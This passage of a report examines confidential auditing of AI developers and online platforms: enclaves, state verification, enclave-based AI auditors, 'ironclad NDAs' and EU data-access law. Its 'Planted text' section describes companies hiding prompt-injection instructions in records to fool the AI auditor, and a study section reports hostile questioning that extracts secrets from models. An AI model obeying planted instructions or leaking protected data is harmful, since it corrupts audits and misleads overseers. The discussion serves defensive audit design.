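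Such a contract has the same weakness as a promise of zero data retention, in that the host keeps most of the evidence of a breach. The contract still gives better protection, because extracting the questions from an enclave with an interposer takes equipment, planning and usually access to both the building and the operating system. Nobody does that by mistake, and an employee asked to do it would know it was wrong.

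The contract is most useful with a neutral host that sells its services to many customers, because a proven case of tampering could cost it far more than the damages. If the developer is the host, the evaluator would find it hard to sue a company whose cooperation it needs for the next audit.

### Verification between rival states

A contract with a host depends on a court to enforce it. Two rival governments that agreed to limit AI development would have no such court, and each would have a motive to cheat and the means to attack hardware. The manufacturers do not claim to protect against attacks that cut open a chip's packaging. Gu and colleagues describe these attacks as difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but a government laboratory could afford to destroy many chips while learning how to carry them out.

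In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led from the University of Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine how states could check each other's compliance. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work. A state would then have to show what its computers were doing without revealing the secrets on them to its rival.

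They propose a scheme with two parts. States would install simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centres. They would also create a mutually verified data centre, whose hardware and code both sides had checked, to run computations on confidential material without revealing it. A neutral location is one of the options they consider. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules for AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their estimates vary a lot between types of agreement:

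| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

These are expert judgements, and the two changes from "no" depend on equipment that states would first have to develop and install. The mutually verified data centre would address the problem of custody because, with guards or inspectors from both sides present, neither side could easily attach an interposer unseen. It would be harder to assure both sides that the chips were sound when they arrived.

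*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers hardware auditability the biggest problem with using enclaves to govern AI. The term roughly means whether outsiders can check that a chip works as its maker describes. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so to trust their chips, China would have to believe that none of them had built in a secret weakness or given its signing keys to the US government. Gloria Z wrote the paper during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and notes that it does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

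Gloria Z is more hopeful about software. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use enclaves to offer private AI services. These services need many of the same things as an inspector, such as a way to protect models too large for one enclave and a way for outsiders to check the code, so companies have a commercial reason to develop them. That argument works less well for hardware, because people using a private chatbot may be content to trust both the chip's manufacturer and the company that runs the data centre. They may never create much demand for a chip that a suspicious foreign government could inspect completely.

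Simpler equipment may offer a way around this. Gloria Z gives the example of a network cable, whose physical capacity limits how much data can pass through it whatever the software does. Two states could each measure a cable or take apart a single-purpose device, but they cannot inspect a modern GPU and its closed firmware nearly as thoroughly. A low-capacity cable out of the mutually verified data centre could make stealing a large model very slow, even if every enclave inside had failed. It would do much less to protect a short secret, such as a list of test questions or an encryption key.

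If inspectors found an interposer, the injured state could not sue, but it could publish the evidence, impose sanctions, or leave the agreement and resume the work it had given up. Those threats may deter cheating, as they have in arms control, but only if the state discovers the cheating before its rival has gained a decisive lead. A forged attestation report could hide the cheating until then, so states would have reason to keep their own inspectors beside the machines.

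## An AI auditor sealed inside an enclave

People who inspect confidential records remember some of what they read, so companies usually ask them to sign an NDA. A language model in an enclave could read the same records, answer a few agreed questions and then lose all memory of the records. *Auditor-in-a-Box* (Rinberg, 2026) describes a design for such an auditor and a working prototype.

Shumailov and colleagues (2025) had argued slightly earlier, in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, that a capable model could act as the trusted third party when two sides each have data they won't show the other. The model would keep no memory between uses, and strict rules would limit what went in and came out.

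A language model can also answer questions that are hard to write a program for. Ordinary software can count the test answers that broke a rule, but it can't read a year of safety memos and judge whether managers took a warning seriously.

### How the auditor works

The two parties first write a plan that lists the inputs, each step of the work and the exact output. Some steps are ordinary code, and others are written instructions for a named open model. Both parties sign the plan, check the enclave's attestation and upload their encrypted data. The enclave runs only the signed plan, so neither party can add a question later without the other's signature.

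In Rinberg's worked example, a user uploads a batch of chat messages that an AI company never sees. The company may ask only what percentage of the conversations are about work. The auditor first checks that the company's question is within the agreed scope, then sorts the conversations. Before releasing the totals, the enclave checks them for personal details and for groups with fewer than three members.

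Because ordinary code controls the output, the parties can restrict it to a single yes or no. The enclave then releases at most one bit per run, even if the model malfunctions or one party tricks it.

The model is open so that both parties can inspect it and test the plan on sample data. They need to do this because a small change in wording can change how a model classifies a record. People would still have to negotiate the terms that the enclave enforces. Rinberg compares the process to drafting a contract and thinks it needs better software, something like a shared document editor for plans.

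### Monitoring customers and repeating audits

The first of Rinberg's two proposed uses is to let an AI company look for misuse without giving it free access to customers' conversations. Companies want to examine many conversations together because several harmless-looking requests can add up to a dangerous one. The same software could also search for, say, customers' political views, so customers want to know that the company isn't doing that.

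Under this scheme, the company would store the conversations encrypted with a key that only the enclave held. The company and the customer would sign a plan listing what the company may look for. According to a companion paper, *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (2026), the enclave would never evaluate a query outside that list.

Rinberg calls this "ZDR-lite", after zero data retention, and acknowledges that the conversations still exist and could leak. As with zero data retention, the customer would also have to trust the company not to keep an unencrypted copy of each prompt, unless the model answering the prompts also ran in an enclave.

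The other use is a recurring audit. An evaluator, such as a member of METR's staff, would first get broad access to a company and work out which questions were worth asking. One might be whether the company trains its models on their chains of thought. The evaluator would turn that question into a plan, and the enclave might then release one bit a week. The evaluator would return occasionally to check that the enclave was still connected to the company's real systems and to look for new questions.

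This arrangement combines the enclave with a company-wide audit that only people can carry out. The company would presumably want an NDA for the evaluator's visits. The enclave would handle the routine checks between visits, which might otherwise require the company to send the evaluator confidential records every week.

### What the tests found

Rinberg's prototype runs example plans in a real enclave, but anyone can log in as both parties and see both sides' data. Nobody with a real motive to break it has tested it. Rinberg's post gives no accuracy figures, but two studies of similar systems do.

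In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) ran three small open models in an enclave with an Intel TDX processor and an NVIDIA H100. In one task, a model answered questions about a private document in which some details, such as names and places, were secret. They then wrote hostile questions to extract the secrets, and indirect ones that asked the model to describe the secrets or spell them out.

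They both trained the models to resist hostile questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite any that revealed a secret. The table shows how often answers leaked a secret, directly or in paraphrase, and how closely answers to ordinary questions matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Ministral-8B | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks from hostile questions, no defences | 100% | 100% | 59% |
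| Leaks from hostile questions, both defences | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Leaks from indirect questions, no defences | 64% | 49% | 66% |
| Leaks from indirect questions, both defences | 2% | 5% | 3% |
| Match with correct answers, no defences | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Match with correct answers, both defences | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The enclave did not stop the undefended models from leaking, because they revealed the confidential information in their answers. The defences worked well, but a 3% leak rate is still a problem if a hostile party can keep asking questions. If each attempt were independent, 40 questions would give about a 70% chance of at least one leak. The true rate may also be higher than 3%, because Duddu and He used Qwen3-8B both to catch paraphrased leaks and to count the ones that got through, so the count might omit leaks that the first check missed.

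The defences also took time. A model answered a question in two or three seconds, but checking the answer took another nine and rewriting it took about 29 more. An auditor that can output only yes or no needs these defences less, because it cannot print a name.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) tested something closer to an audit. A questioner sends questions to a model, which searches the audited party's files and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With four possible replies, each answer reveals at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits per session. That is too little to reveal a 256-bit encryption key, but four sessions could be enough, so the limit has to apply to the total across repeated audits.

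Rowstron took 21 computer science papers with public code and treated the code as private. The questioner, also a language model, broke broad questions into smaller ones. The system concluded that 18 of the projects fully implemented the matching paper, two did so partly and one did not. When Rowstron supplied a randomly chosen wrong paper, the system answered "no" for all 21. Each audit with the correct paper took 20 to 85 minutes.

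The system was less consistent on matters of judgement. Three questions concerned only the code: whether it seemed complete and tested, whether its quality was good, and whether its cryptography was correct. Supplying the wrong paper should not have affected the answers, yet 18 of the 63 changed. In five projects, the verdict on the cryptography switched between yes and no.

As a further check, Rowstron gave a coding tool from Google full access to the papers, the code and the system's verdicts. The tool disagreed with 11 of the system's 105 answers. In one case, the system had judged a project complete and tested, but the tool found that the project's source files were empty skeletons. The tool and the system both used Google's Gemini models, so they may have shared some mistakes that the comparison could not reveal.

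These results are encouraging for questions with a clear factual answer. They provide little evidence about secrecy, because Rowstron only simulated the enclave and sent the code to a Gemini model on Google's servers. The design also allows a smaller model to run inside the enclave, but Rowstron did not test how well such a model would perform audits. Open models have improved a lot since, which should help.

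### Planted text

A company can hide instructions to the auditor in its own records, for example in a code comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is a particular danger here because the company knows which open model will read the records and can practise on a copy until it finds wording that works.

Rinberg suggests listing several models in the plan and having the enclave pick one at random, so that planted text would have to fool all of them. But text that fooled only two models out of five would still succeed 40% of the time. Each party could also add its own filter to detect planted text and keep it secret, so that the other could not practise against it. If a filter caught someone, Rinberg suggests an ordinary response, such as a lawsuit.

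Rowstron also relies on punishment. Before the audit starts, the company must supply a fingerprint of every file, so it can't change a file in response to the questions. Both sides sign a running record of everything the auditor reads. Rowstron accepts that planted text may still produce a clean verdict, but argues that the company would leave signed proof of its cheating.

The weakness is that the company holds most of this proof. The enclave encrypts the full record with the company's key, so the questioner can't read it without the company's cooperation. A court could order the company to decrypt it, but someone would first need a reason to suspect cheating, and the questioner has seen only one-word answers. The questioner may ask whether the files contain planted instructions, but a model that has already followed them may not answer reliably.

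### Missing records and wrong answers

A company can leave out incriminating files instead of tricking the auditor. Fingerprints show that nobody altered the files during the audit, but not that the company supplied every relevant file. The auditor could find that none of the training runs in the records it received used a forbidden dataset, even though the company carried out such a run elsewhere.

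The company would find it harder to withhold records if the enclave were connected directly to its data centre than if staff chose what to upload. Someone would still have to confirm that the enclave was connected to every relevant system, which is why the evaluator makes return visits. The AI auditor may also lack context it needs to answer a question, such as how the company schedules its computing jobs, if the records don't explain it.

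Rinberg's design lets a company appeal if it thinks the auditor has wrongly accused it. For example, the auditor might mistake an internal product name for the name of a public figure. The company could correct an error in the data or propose another question whose answer would clear it. A public ledger would record each appeal, so people could see if a company kept changing its data until it passed.

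Rinberg thinks this process could resolve "basically any dispute", and that the parties could therefore set the auditor to flag anything doubtful. That seems too optimistic, because the evidence that would clear a company may never have been in its records, for instance if managers discussed a decision only in person. If the auditor wrongly clears a company, the mistake is even harder to correct, because the company has no reason to appeal and the outside party can't see the records.

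An auditor limited to agreed questions also cannot volunteer anything, such as evidence of a crime that it came across while checking something else.

### The "ironclad NDA"

The case for replacing NDAs with such a system comes from economics. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers an inventor who wants to sell an idea. The buyer will not pay without seeing the idea, but once they have seen it, they can use it without paying. The economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) described this problem.

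Suppose the idea is worth $10 million to the buyer, and the inventor could earn $4 million by developing it alone. A sale would create $6 million of extra value. But if the buyer can take whatever the inventor reveals, the inventor is better off revealing nothing, and no sale happens. An NDA may help, but the inventor still has to detect any misuse, prove it and sue.

Stephenson and colleagues propose an "ironclad NDA", in which each side sends an AI agent into an enclave. The seller's agent reveals the whole invention, and the buyer's agent assesses it and makes an offer. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise it deletes everything. In their model the two sides split the extra value equally, so the price would be $7 million and each would be $3 million better off.

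They also explain why a zero-knowledge proof might not be enough. A seller could prove that a product lifts 10,000 pounds and uses very little petrol, and a buyer expecting a forklift might receive an elephant. An agent that can see the product is more likely to know what to ask. This is also a reason to prefer an AI auditor to a proof of a few properties chosen in advance.

### How much an enclave can protect

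Stephenson and colleagues recognise that enclaves can fail, so they suggest dividing the secret among enclaves from several providers, so that k providers would have to collude to recover it. Let V be the secret's value, p the probability that someone detects any one provider's breach, and C the penalty each provider pays if the group is caught.

If the breaches are independent, the whole group escapes detection with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Each member then gains V/k. Otherwise, with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, each pays C. Collusion does not pay as long as the expected gain is no larger than the expected penalty:

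(1 − p)ᵏ × V/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] × C

Multiplying both sides by k and dividing by (1 − p)ᵏ gives the limit:

V ≤ k[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]C / (1 − p)ᵏ

Stephenson and colleagues state this limit correctly, but the inequality just before it in their main text uses pᵏ as the probability of detection. That is the probability of detecting all k breaches, which falls as k grows. Their appendix uses the correct expression.

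The table shows the result when p is 0.5 and C is $10 million. Under the formula, a provider that is caught gains nothing from the secret, but a penalty cannot make the provider forget it. If the thieves keep the full benefit even when caught, the limit falls to k[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ]C, as shown in the last column.

| Providers that must collude | Chance of detection | Value protected | Value protected if thieves keep the benefit |
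|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $10 million | $5 million |
| 2 | 75% | $60 million | $15 million |
| 3 | 87.5% | $210 million | $26 million |

A 50% chance of detection is a high estimate for attacks that may leave no trace. In their appendix, Stephenson and colleagues use 0.5% for a single breach. With that figure and the same $10 million penalty, three providers would protect only about $450,000.

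The appendix nevertheless arrives at a limit of about $1.03 billion, because it assumes that a detected breach would end all future profits from selling enclave services, a penalty it estimates at about $7.5 billion per provider. It also assumes that larger conspiracies are easier to detect. Stephenson and colleagues call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc".

A secret is also easier to divide while it is in storage than while a model is reading it. A language model in one enclave needs the whole text, so whoever breaks into that enclave gets all of it. Multi-party computation can instead work on the separate pieces, but Duddu and He cite a system of this kind that took about five minutes per token on a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 500-token reply would take nearly two days. For now, an AI auditor's records will therefore probably depend on a single enclave and be subject to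 the limit for one provider. The 2025 hardware attacks showed that the owner of the machine, acting alone, can break some of these enclaves.

### Who imposes the penalty

If the penalty C is zero, the formula gives a protected value of zero, however many providers there are. The penalty has to come from outside the hardware. A court could award damages, a contract could set them in advance, or a regulator could issue a fine. Customers could also leave without a lawsuit, but only if there is convincing public evidence of the breach.

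Stephenson and colleagues include legal and reputational costs in C. They call their system a substitute for NDAs in one place and a "powerful supplement" to them in another, and they recommend clearer liability for breaches. "Supplement" fits their formula better, because the inventor still needs a credible threat against the companies that run the enclaves, even though the enclave removes the need to watch everything a buyer does with an idea after a failed negotiation.

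In an audit, those companies may include the developer, which an evaluator may be reluctant to sue.

### Selling an idea and auditing a company

The economic model's conclusion that the owner will disclose fully doesn't extend from sales to audits. An inventor gains by showing the agent everything, since a more valuable invention gets a higher price, but a company under audit may gain by hiding its worst records.

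Deleting everything after a failed sale is fair because it leaves both sides where they started. But if a developer had to approve the release of an audit's findings, it could refuse after seeing a bad result, and the enclave would delete the finding along with the secrets. Rowstron's design has a similar problem, since the auditor certifies each answer only after the audited party countersigns it. The problem is milder there because the questioner would see a refusal.

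The parties could avoid this by agreeing beforehand that the enclave will publish its answers whatever they are, as the Cambridge protocol does with scores. The enclave could still delete the records. A contract or a law could require the company to explain why an interrupted audit produced no result.

Mistakes also have different consequences in an audit than in the sale. In the sale, the buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, which caps how much the agent can overpay, and the seller's agent can reject a low offer. An audit has no equivalent limit. If the auditor wrongly clears a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on people who were not party to the agreement.

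### Whether language models respond to evidence of an enclave

The "ironclad NDA" works only if the seller's agent will reveal the invention. Bottazzi and Park became interested in this question after an experiment with the board game Diplomacy, as they report in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026). They had expected AI players to form more alliances when negotiating in a protected setting, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

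They then asked ten language models to act as an inventor's agent and reply to a buyer who wanted technical details. They varied the security information in the prompt, and in some runs the agent could call a tool that reported whether the enclave's attestation was valid. The 2,000 runs covered ten inventions. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

| Evidence given to the agent | Average of ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
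|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that there is no enclave | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Statement that there is an enclave | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Same statement, attestation passes | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Same statement, attestation fails | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 |

All ten models revealed less when the attestation failed than when they had only the statement. When the attestation succeeded, seven models revealed more and three revealed less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that the models could recognise a warning but could not reliably recognise safety.

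The drop for GPT-4o after a successful check is odd and may not reflect distrust. At least half of its replies in that condition revealed nothing, so it may have had trouble continuing the negotiation after using the tool. The tool returned a prepared message rather than checking a real enclave. The models are no longer the newest, and current ones may behave differently.

This matters less for an AI auditor than for a negotiator. The company's ordinary software can verify the attestation before uploading any records, and the auditor's output rules apply whether or not the model believes it is in an enclave. A negotiating agent also needs ordinary software to verify the attestation, because it can't check a signature by reading a message that the check succeeded. In the experiment, an unsupported statement raised the average score from 0.30 to 0.45. A dishonest buyer could exploit that by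 telling an agent on an ordinary server that it was in an enclave.

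## Access to platform data: from Social Science One to the EU Digital Services Act

An AI auditor in an enclave can examine only the records a company loads into it. Researchers who study social media have had a similar problem for years, because only the platforms have records of what their users saw and what their algorithms recommended. Some platforms have shared data voluntarily, and EU law now requires the largest ones to share it.

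### Facebook's contract with researchers

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One in 2018 to give academics access to Facebook data about elections and democracy. Foundations paid for it, and the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, vetted the researchers. According to *Platform Transparency*, Persily's 2022 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Facebook had no say in which researchers or projects got approval.

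The researchers and their universities had to sign Facebook's *Research Data Agreement*, an NDA with many extra duties. They could not copy the data, try to identify anyone in it, or combine it with other data without permission. They had to report a suspected breach within 72 hours and tell Facebook about any work for its competitors. Facebook could audit their compliance, make them work in a supervised room on its premises, and ask a court for an injunction.

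Facebook saw drafts at least 30 days before publication, but only to check for personal data or its own confidential information. After that, the researchers could publish. In their commentary on the agreement, King and Persily called the lack of a company veto critical to the project's independence. They also promised that members of Social Science One's commission would report publicly if Facebook abused its right to review.

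Facebook promised much less about the data, which it supplied "AS IS" with no warranty of accuracy, and it could refuse a request or withdraw its software at any time. It did agree to defend researchers against claims over its own privacy violations. But researchers who received faulty data had almost no remedy, although Facebook had several against careless researchers.

### How differential privacy works

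The contract did not resolve the privacy objections. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic passed Facebook data to a political consulting firm, which allegedly used it to profile voters. Within weeks of Social Science One's launch, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, complained to regulators that the project would violate EU law and Facebook's 2011 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Facebook later paid $5 billion to settle with the FTC over the scandal.

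King and Persily (2020), in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, write that they had expected three precautions to be enough: summarising the data by web link, vetting the researchers and auditing their analyses. After more than a year of discussion they agreed to add differential privacy, which they describe as "a technological solution to a political problem", though they still did not think the law required it.

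Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a researcher sees. In its basic form, a randomised procedure M meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The parameter ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. To publish a count this way, a company can add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 in this example. This noise barely changes a count of 50,000 clicks but hides a count of five. Each further result uses up more ε, so data owners set a total privacy budget.

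The privacy protection in Social Science One's data applied to single actions, such as one person clicking one link. Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* calls this "plausible deniability", because nobody could tell from the data whether a particular person had taken that action.

The noise can also mislead researchers. Suppose a researcher estimates how strongly one quantity, x, predicts another, but has only a noisy version of x. In a simple regression, the estimate shrinks on average:

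estimated slope = true slope × variance of x / (variance of x + variance of the noise)

If the noise varies as much as x does, the relationship looks half as strong as it is. King and a co-author warn that noise can also exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign in more complicated analyses, and they adapt statistical methods to correct for it. These corrections are possible because Facebook chose the noise and could tell researchers how much it had added, but they can't account for data that Facebook unknowingly left out.

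### The missing Facebook users

King and Persily had expected to deliver the data in two months, but it took twenty. In December 2019, Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* said that scholars had received only a "light" dataset of very limited scientific value, and that funders had begun to withdraw. It warned that "all findings rest on trust that the platforms have provided complete, accurate data" and asked public authorities to help develop independent checks.

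The full dataset arrived early in 2020. It held more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links, including what kinds of people had viewed, shared or reacted to each one. It covered only links that users had shared publicly more than 100 times.

In September 2021 Facebook announced that the US data omitted everyone whose political leaning it could not detect. That was roughly half of its US users, according to Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. Persily says the data omitted about a third of the US population. The two figures may be consistent, since not every American used Facebook.

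*Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) credits the discovery to Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino, who compared the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular posts. Persily credits Facebook's own data scientists. Perhaps Giglietto noticed the discrepancy and the data scientists found its cause. Giglietto was also one of the advisers who signed the 2019 warning.

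Researchers had used the data for about two years by then, and some told reporters that they had lost months of work or that doctoral degrees were at risk. Facebook apologised and sent corrected data within a month, according to Persily. Its contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, so the researchers had no obvious claim for compensation.

Allen and colleagues had used the dataset to estimate how often people on Facebook clicked on fake news, so they could measure the effect of the error. They compared the dataset with a representative panel run by the research company Nielsen.

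| Data for December 2018 | Share of clicks that went to fake news |
|---|---|
| Nielsen panel, all links | 2.5% |
| Facebook's dataset with the error | 10% |
| Facebook's dataset after correction | 7% |
| Nielsen panel, only links in Facebook's dataset | 7% |

The missing users had clicked on fake news less often than the others. The error therefore made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence against deliberate manipulation.

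The corrected figure was still nearly three times the panel's. Allen and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to the 100-share threshold, because people are more likely to publicly share the fake news links they see than other links. The threshold helped make it harder to identify individuals, so in this case a privacy measure distorted the result more than Facebook's mistake did. But researchers knew about the threshold and could allow for it.

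An enclave would not have prevented the error, because the users were already missing from the file Facebook supplied. Giglietto could find the problem only because he had other data to compare with the file.

### The Christchurch Call trials

In 2019 a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. New Zealand and France responded by launching the Christchurch Call, in which governments and technology companies promised to act against terrorist and violent extremist content online. Their promises included reviewing how algorithms might steer people towards such material.

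In September 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter announced a project to let outside researchers study those algorithms. Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined, which built the software. New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2022), questioned how much the project could achieve without the biggest platforms.

In the first phase, four researchers queried data from LinkedIn and Dailymotion. It ended on 11 November 2023, about 14 months after the announcement. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) mentions similar work with Twitter, but OpenMined's case study for the UK government lists only LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

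Each company loaded records of its algorithm's recommendations onto a server in its own cloud. The server ran PySyft, the software OpenMined later used in its enclave trials. The researchers wrote their code using mock data. At Dailymotion, they then proposed a question, submitted the code and explained what it would do. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run on the real data.

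LinkedIn required the researchers to query its dataset with differential privacy software made by the OpenDP project. According to OpenDP, the dataset had about 70 million rows, each recording the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session.

The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately recommend highly suggestive videos. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, they also found that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos got 75% of the recommendations, while LinkedIn distributed content more evenly. This comparison needs some caution because videos and professional posts are very different kinds of content. The researchers also asked how LinkedIn distributed job postings across industries. None of the questions in OpenMined's summary concerned terrorist content, although that was the reason for the project.

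OpenMined argues that its approach freed the researchers from legal liability, since they could not see the underlying data. That is plausible for this kind of work, because a researcher who receives only noisy statistics has little to leak, and an NDA covering the raw data would add little. The trials are probably the clearest example of technology replacing a confidentiality agreement between a company and the outsiders studying it.

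The researchers still depended on the companies in other ways. Beers and Toner point out that a company could refuse any question. It also chose which records to load and ran the server that produced the answers. If LinkedIn had accidentally omitted half its users, the researchers might have had more trouble noticing than Giglietto did, because they could not browse the data. Beers and Toner suggest that future versions could prevent a company from deleting its algorithm's records to game an audit.

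OpenMined's case study concludes that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. This overstates the evidence, which comes from two companies that had agreed to take part. Even if the conclusion is correct, companies can still refuse outside oversight after losing their best excuse for doing so.

### Why Persily wanted a law

Persily came to believe that voluntary access would never be enough. He told the Senate that companies will always think the disadvantages of sharing data outweigh the benefits until a law pushes them to share it. Social Science One's difficulties are good evidence for his view, because the project had strong academic support, independent funding and a company that had publicly agreed to help.

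Platforms can also cite privacy as a reason to shut researchers out. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers had installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the FTC. In an unusual step, the FTC then said that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from allowing the research.

Persily supported a proposed US law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. It would require large platforms to give vetted researchers secure access to internal data, and would protect researchers against lawsuits and prosecution for collecting public data. He also accepted that disclosure can expose users' private lives or help people get around a platform's rules, so he wanted federal oversight, and criminal penalties for researchers who tried to study individual accounts.

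The UK has been more cautious than the European Union, which has made access for researchers compulsory. UK legislation lets the government create a system of access "if it chooses to do so", according to Ofcom's *Researchers' access to information from regulated online services*.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law passed in 2022, puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data from these services. Under Article 40(12), qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, can get data that is already public on the platform. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can get internal data to study systemic risks, such as threats to elections, children or fundamental rights, and to assess whether the platform's measures against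 those risks work.

For internal data, a regulator chooses the researchers, not the platform. Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. Ireland's coordinator has a large role because many of the biggest platforms have their EU headquarters there. Researchers may apply through the coordinator in their own country, but that coordinator only makes a first assessment.

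Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose who is funding the work. They must show that they need the data and explain how they will keep it secure and confidential. They must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a legal demand called a reasoned request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data or that sharing it would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The platform must propose an alternative, which the coordinator can accept or reject. A platform therefore cannot refuse a request simply by citing trade secrets. Fines for breaking the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

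The European Commission set out the details in a delegated act (binding rules that supplement a law), which it adopted in July 2025 and which took effect on 29 October. Platforms must publish an overview of the data they hold, so researchers know what they can ask for. The act also provides for a central website to handle applications, and it allows platforms and coordinators to use mediation to settle disagreements about requests.

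The coordinator sets the conditions of access according to how sensitive the data is. It may let researchers download less sensitive data and may require a secure processing environment for the rest. In such an environment, researchers work on a controlled computer system whose operator supervises what they view, copy and take away. The system need not be a hardware enclave. If the platform operates the system, it might be able to watch the research, much as pymetrics could presumably have watched its auditors.

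The conditions for access can be legal as well as technical, so a coordinator could require researchers to sign a confidentiality agreement. Unlike in Social Science One, a regulator decides what such an agreement must contain. A researcher who breaks the conditions can lose access, and EU data-protection law applies with or without a signed contract.

The DSA also offers a better way to deal with incomplete data. The Commission can order a platform to provide access to its databases and algorithms and explain them, and it can inspect the company's premises. Social Science One had no such powers. But someone still has to suspect a problem first, so an honest mistake like Facebook's could stay hidden for a long time.

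### The disputes over public data

The early enforcement disputes concerned public data, which platforms already had to share before the delegated act took effect. On 24 October 2025 the Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had broken the rules by making researchers use burdensome procedures and tools. It said this often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

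On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for misleading account verification, a poor advertising archive and restricting researchers' access to data. The Commission objected that X's terms of service banned eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves, and that its application process put unnecessary barriers in their way.

Later that month Democracy Reporting International (2025), a Berlin nonprofit, complained to the Commission about platforms that let researchers analyse public data only inside restrictive technical environments. It wanted researchers to be able to export the data to their own secure systems, since Article 40(12) already requires them to show that they can protect it. It cited YouTube, which lets approved researchers collect public data automatically, as evidence that stricter controls are unnecessary. It also complained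 that LinkedIn, one of the two platforms in the Christchurch Call trials, published very little about how researchers could get access.

The complaint is a warning about technical controls in general. A company that can force researchers to work inside its system can limit which tools they use and what they take away, even when the data isn't confidential. Democracy Reporting International's argument is strong for public data, because anyone using the platform could have seen the same posts. It is weaker for internal records of what each person viewed, which could do real harm if they leaked from a university's server.

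### The AI Act's evaluation power and duty of confidentiality

The EU's AI Act applies some of the same ideas to general-purpose AI models. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate such a model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to tell whether the developer is complying with the act, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, and can request access through the developer's interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

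| | Digital Services Act, Article 40(4) | AI Act, Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the company | Vetted researchers | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints |
| Who demands access | A national coordinator | The Commission |
| What they can get | Internal data needed to study systemic risks | Access to the model, including source code |
| Publication | Researchers must publish their results | No duty to publish in Article 92 |
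| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Article 92 of the AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Until then, outside tests of AI models in Europe depended on the developers' agreement, as in METR's reviews and the GPT-5 tests. The Commission can now fine developers for refusing access or for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. By contrast, a company that supplies data "AS IS" does not guarantee that the data is accurate or complete.

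Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn, including trade secrets and source code. The authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These terms are common in NDAs, but here the developer does not negotiate them and cannot withhold its cooperation to get better ones.

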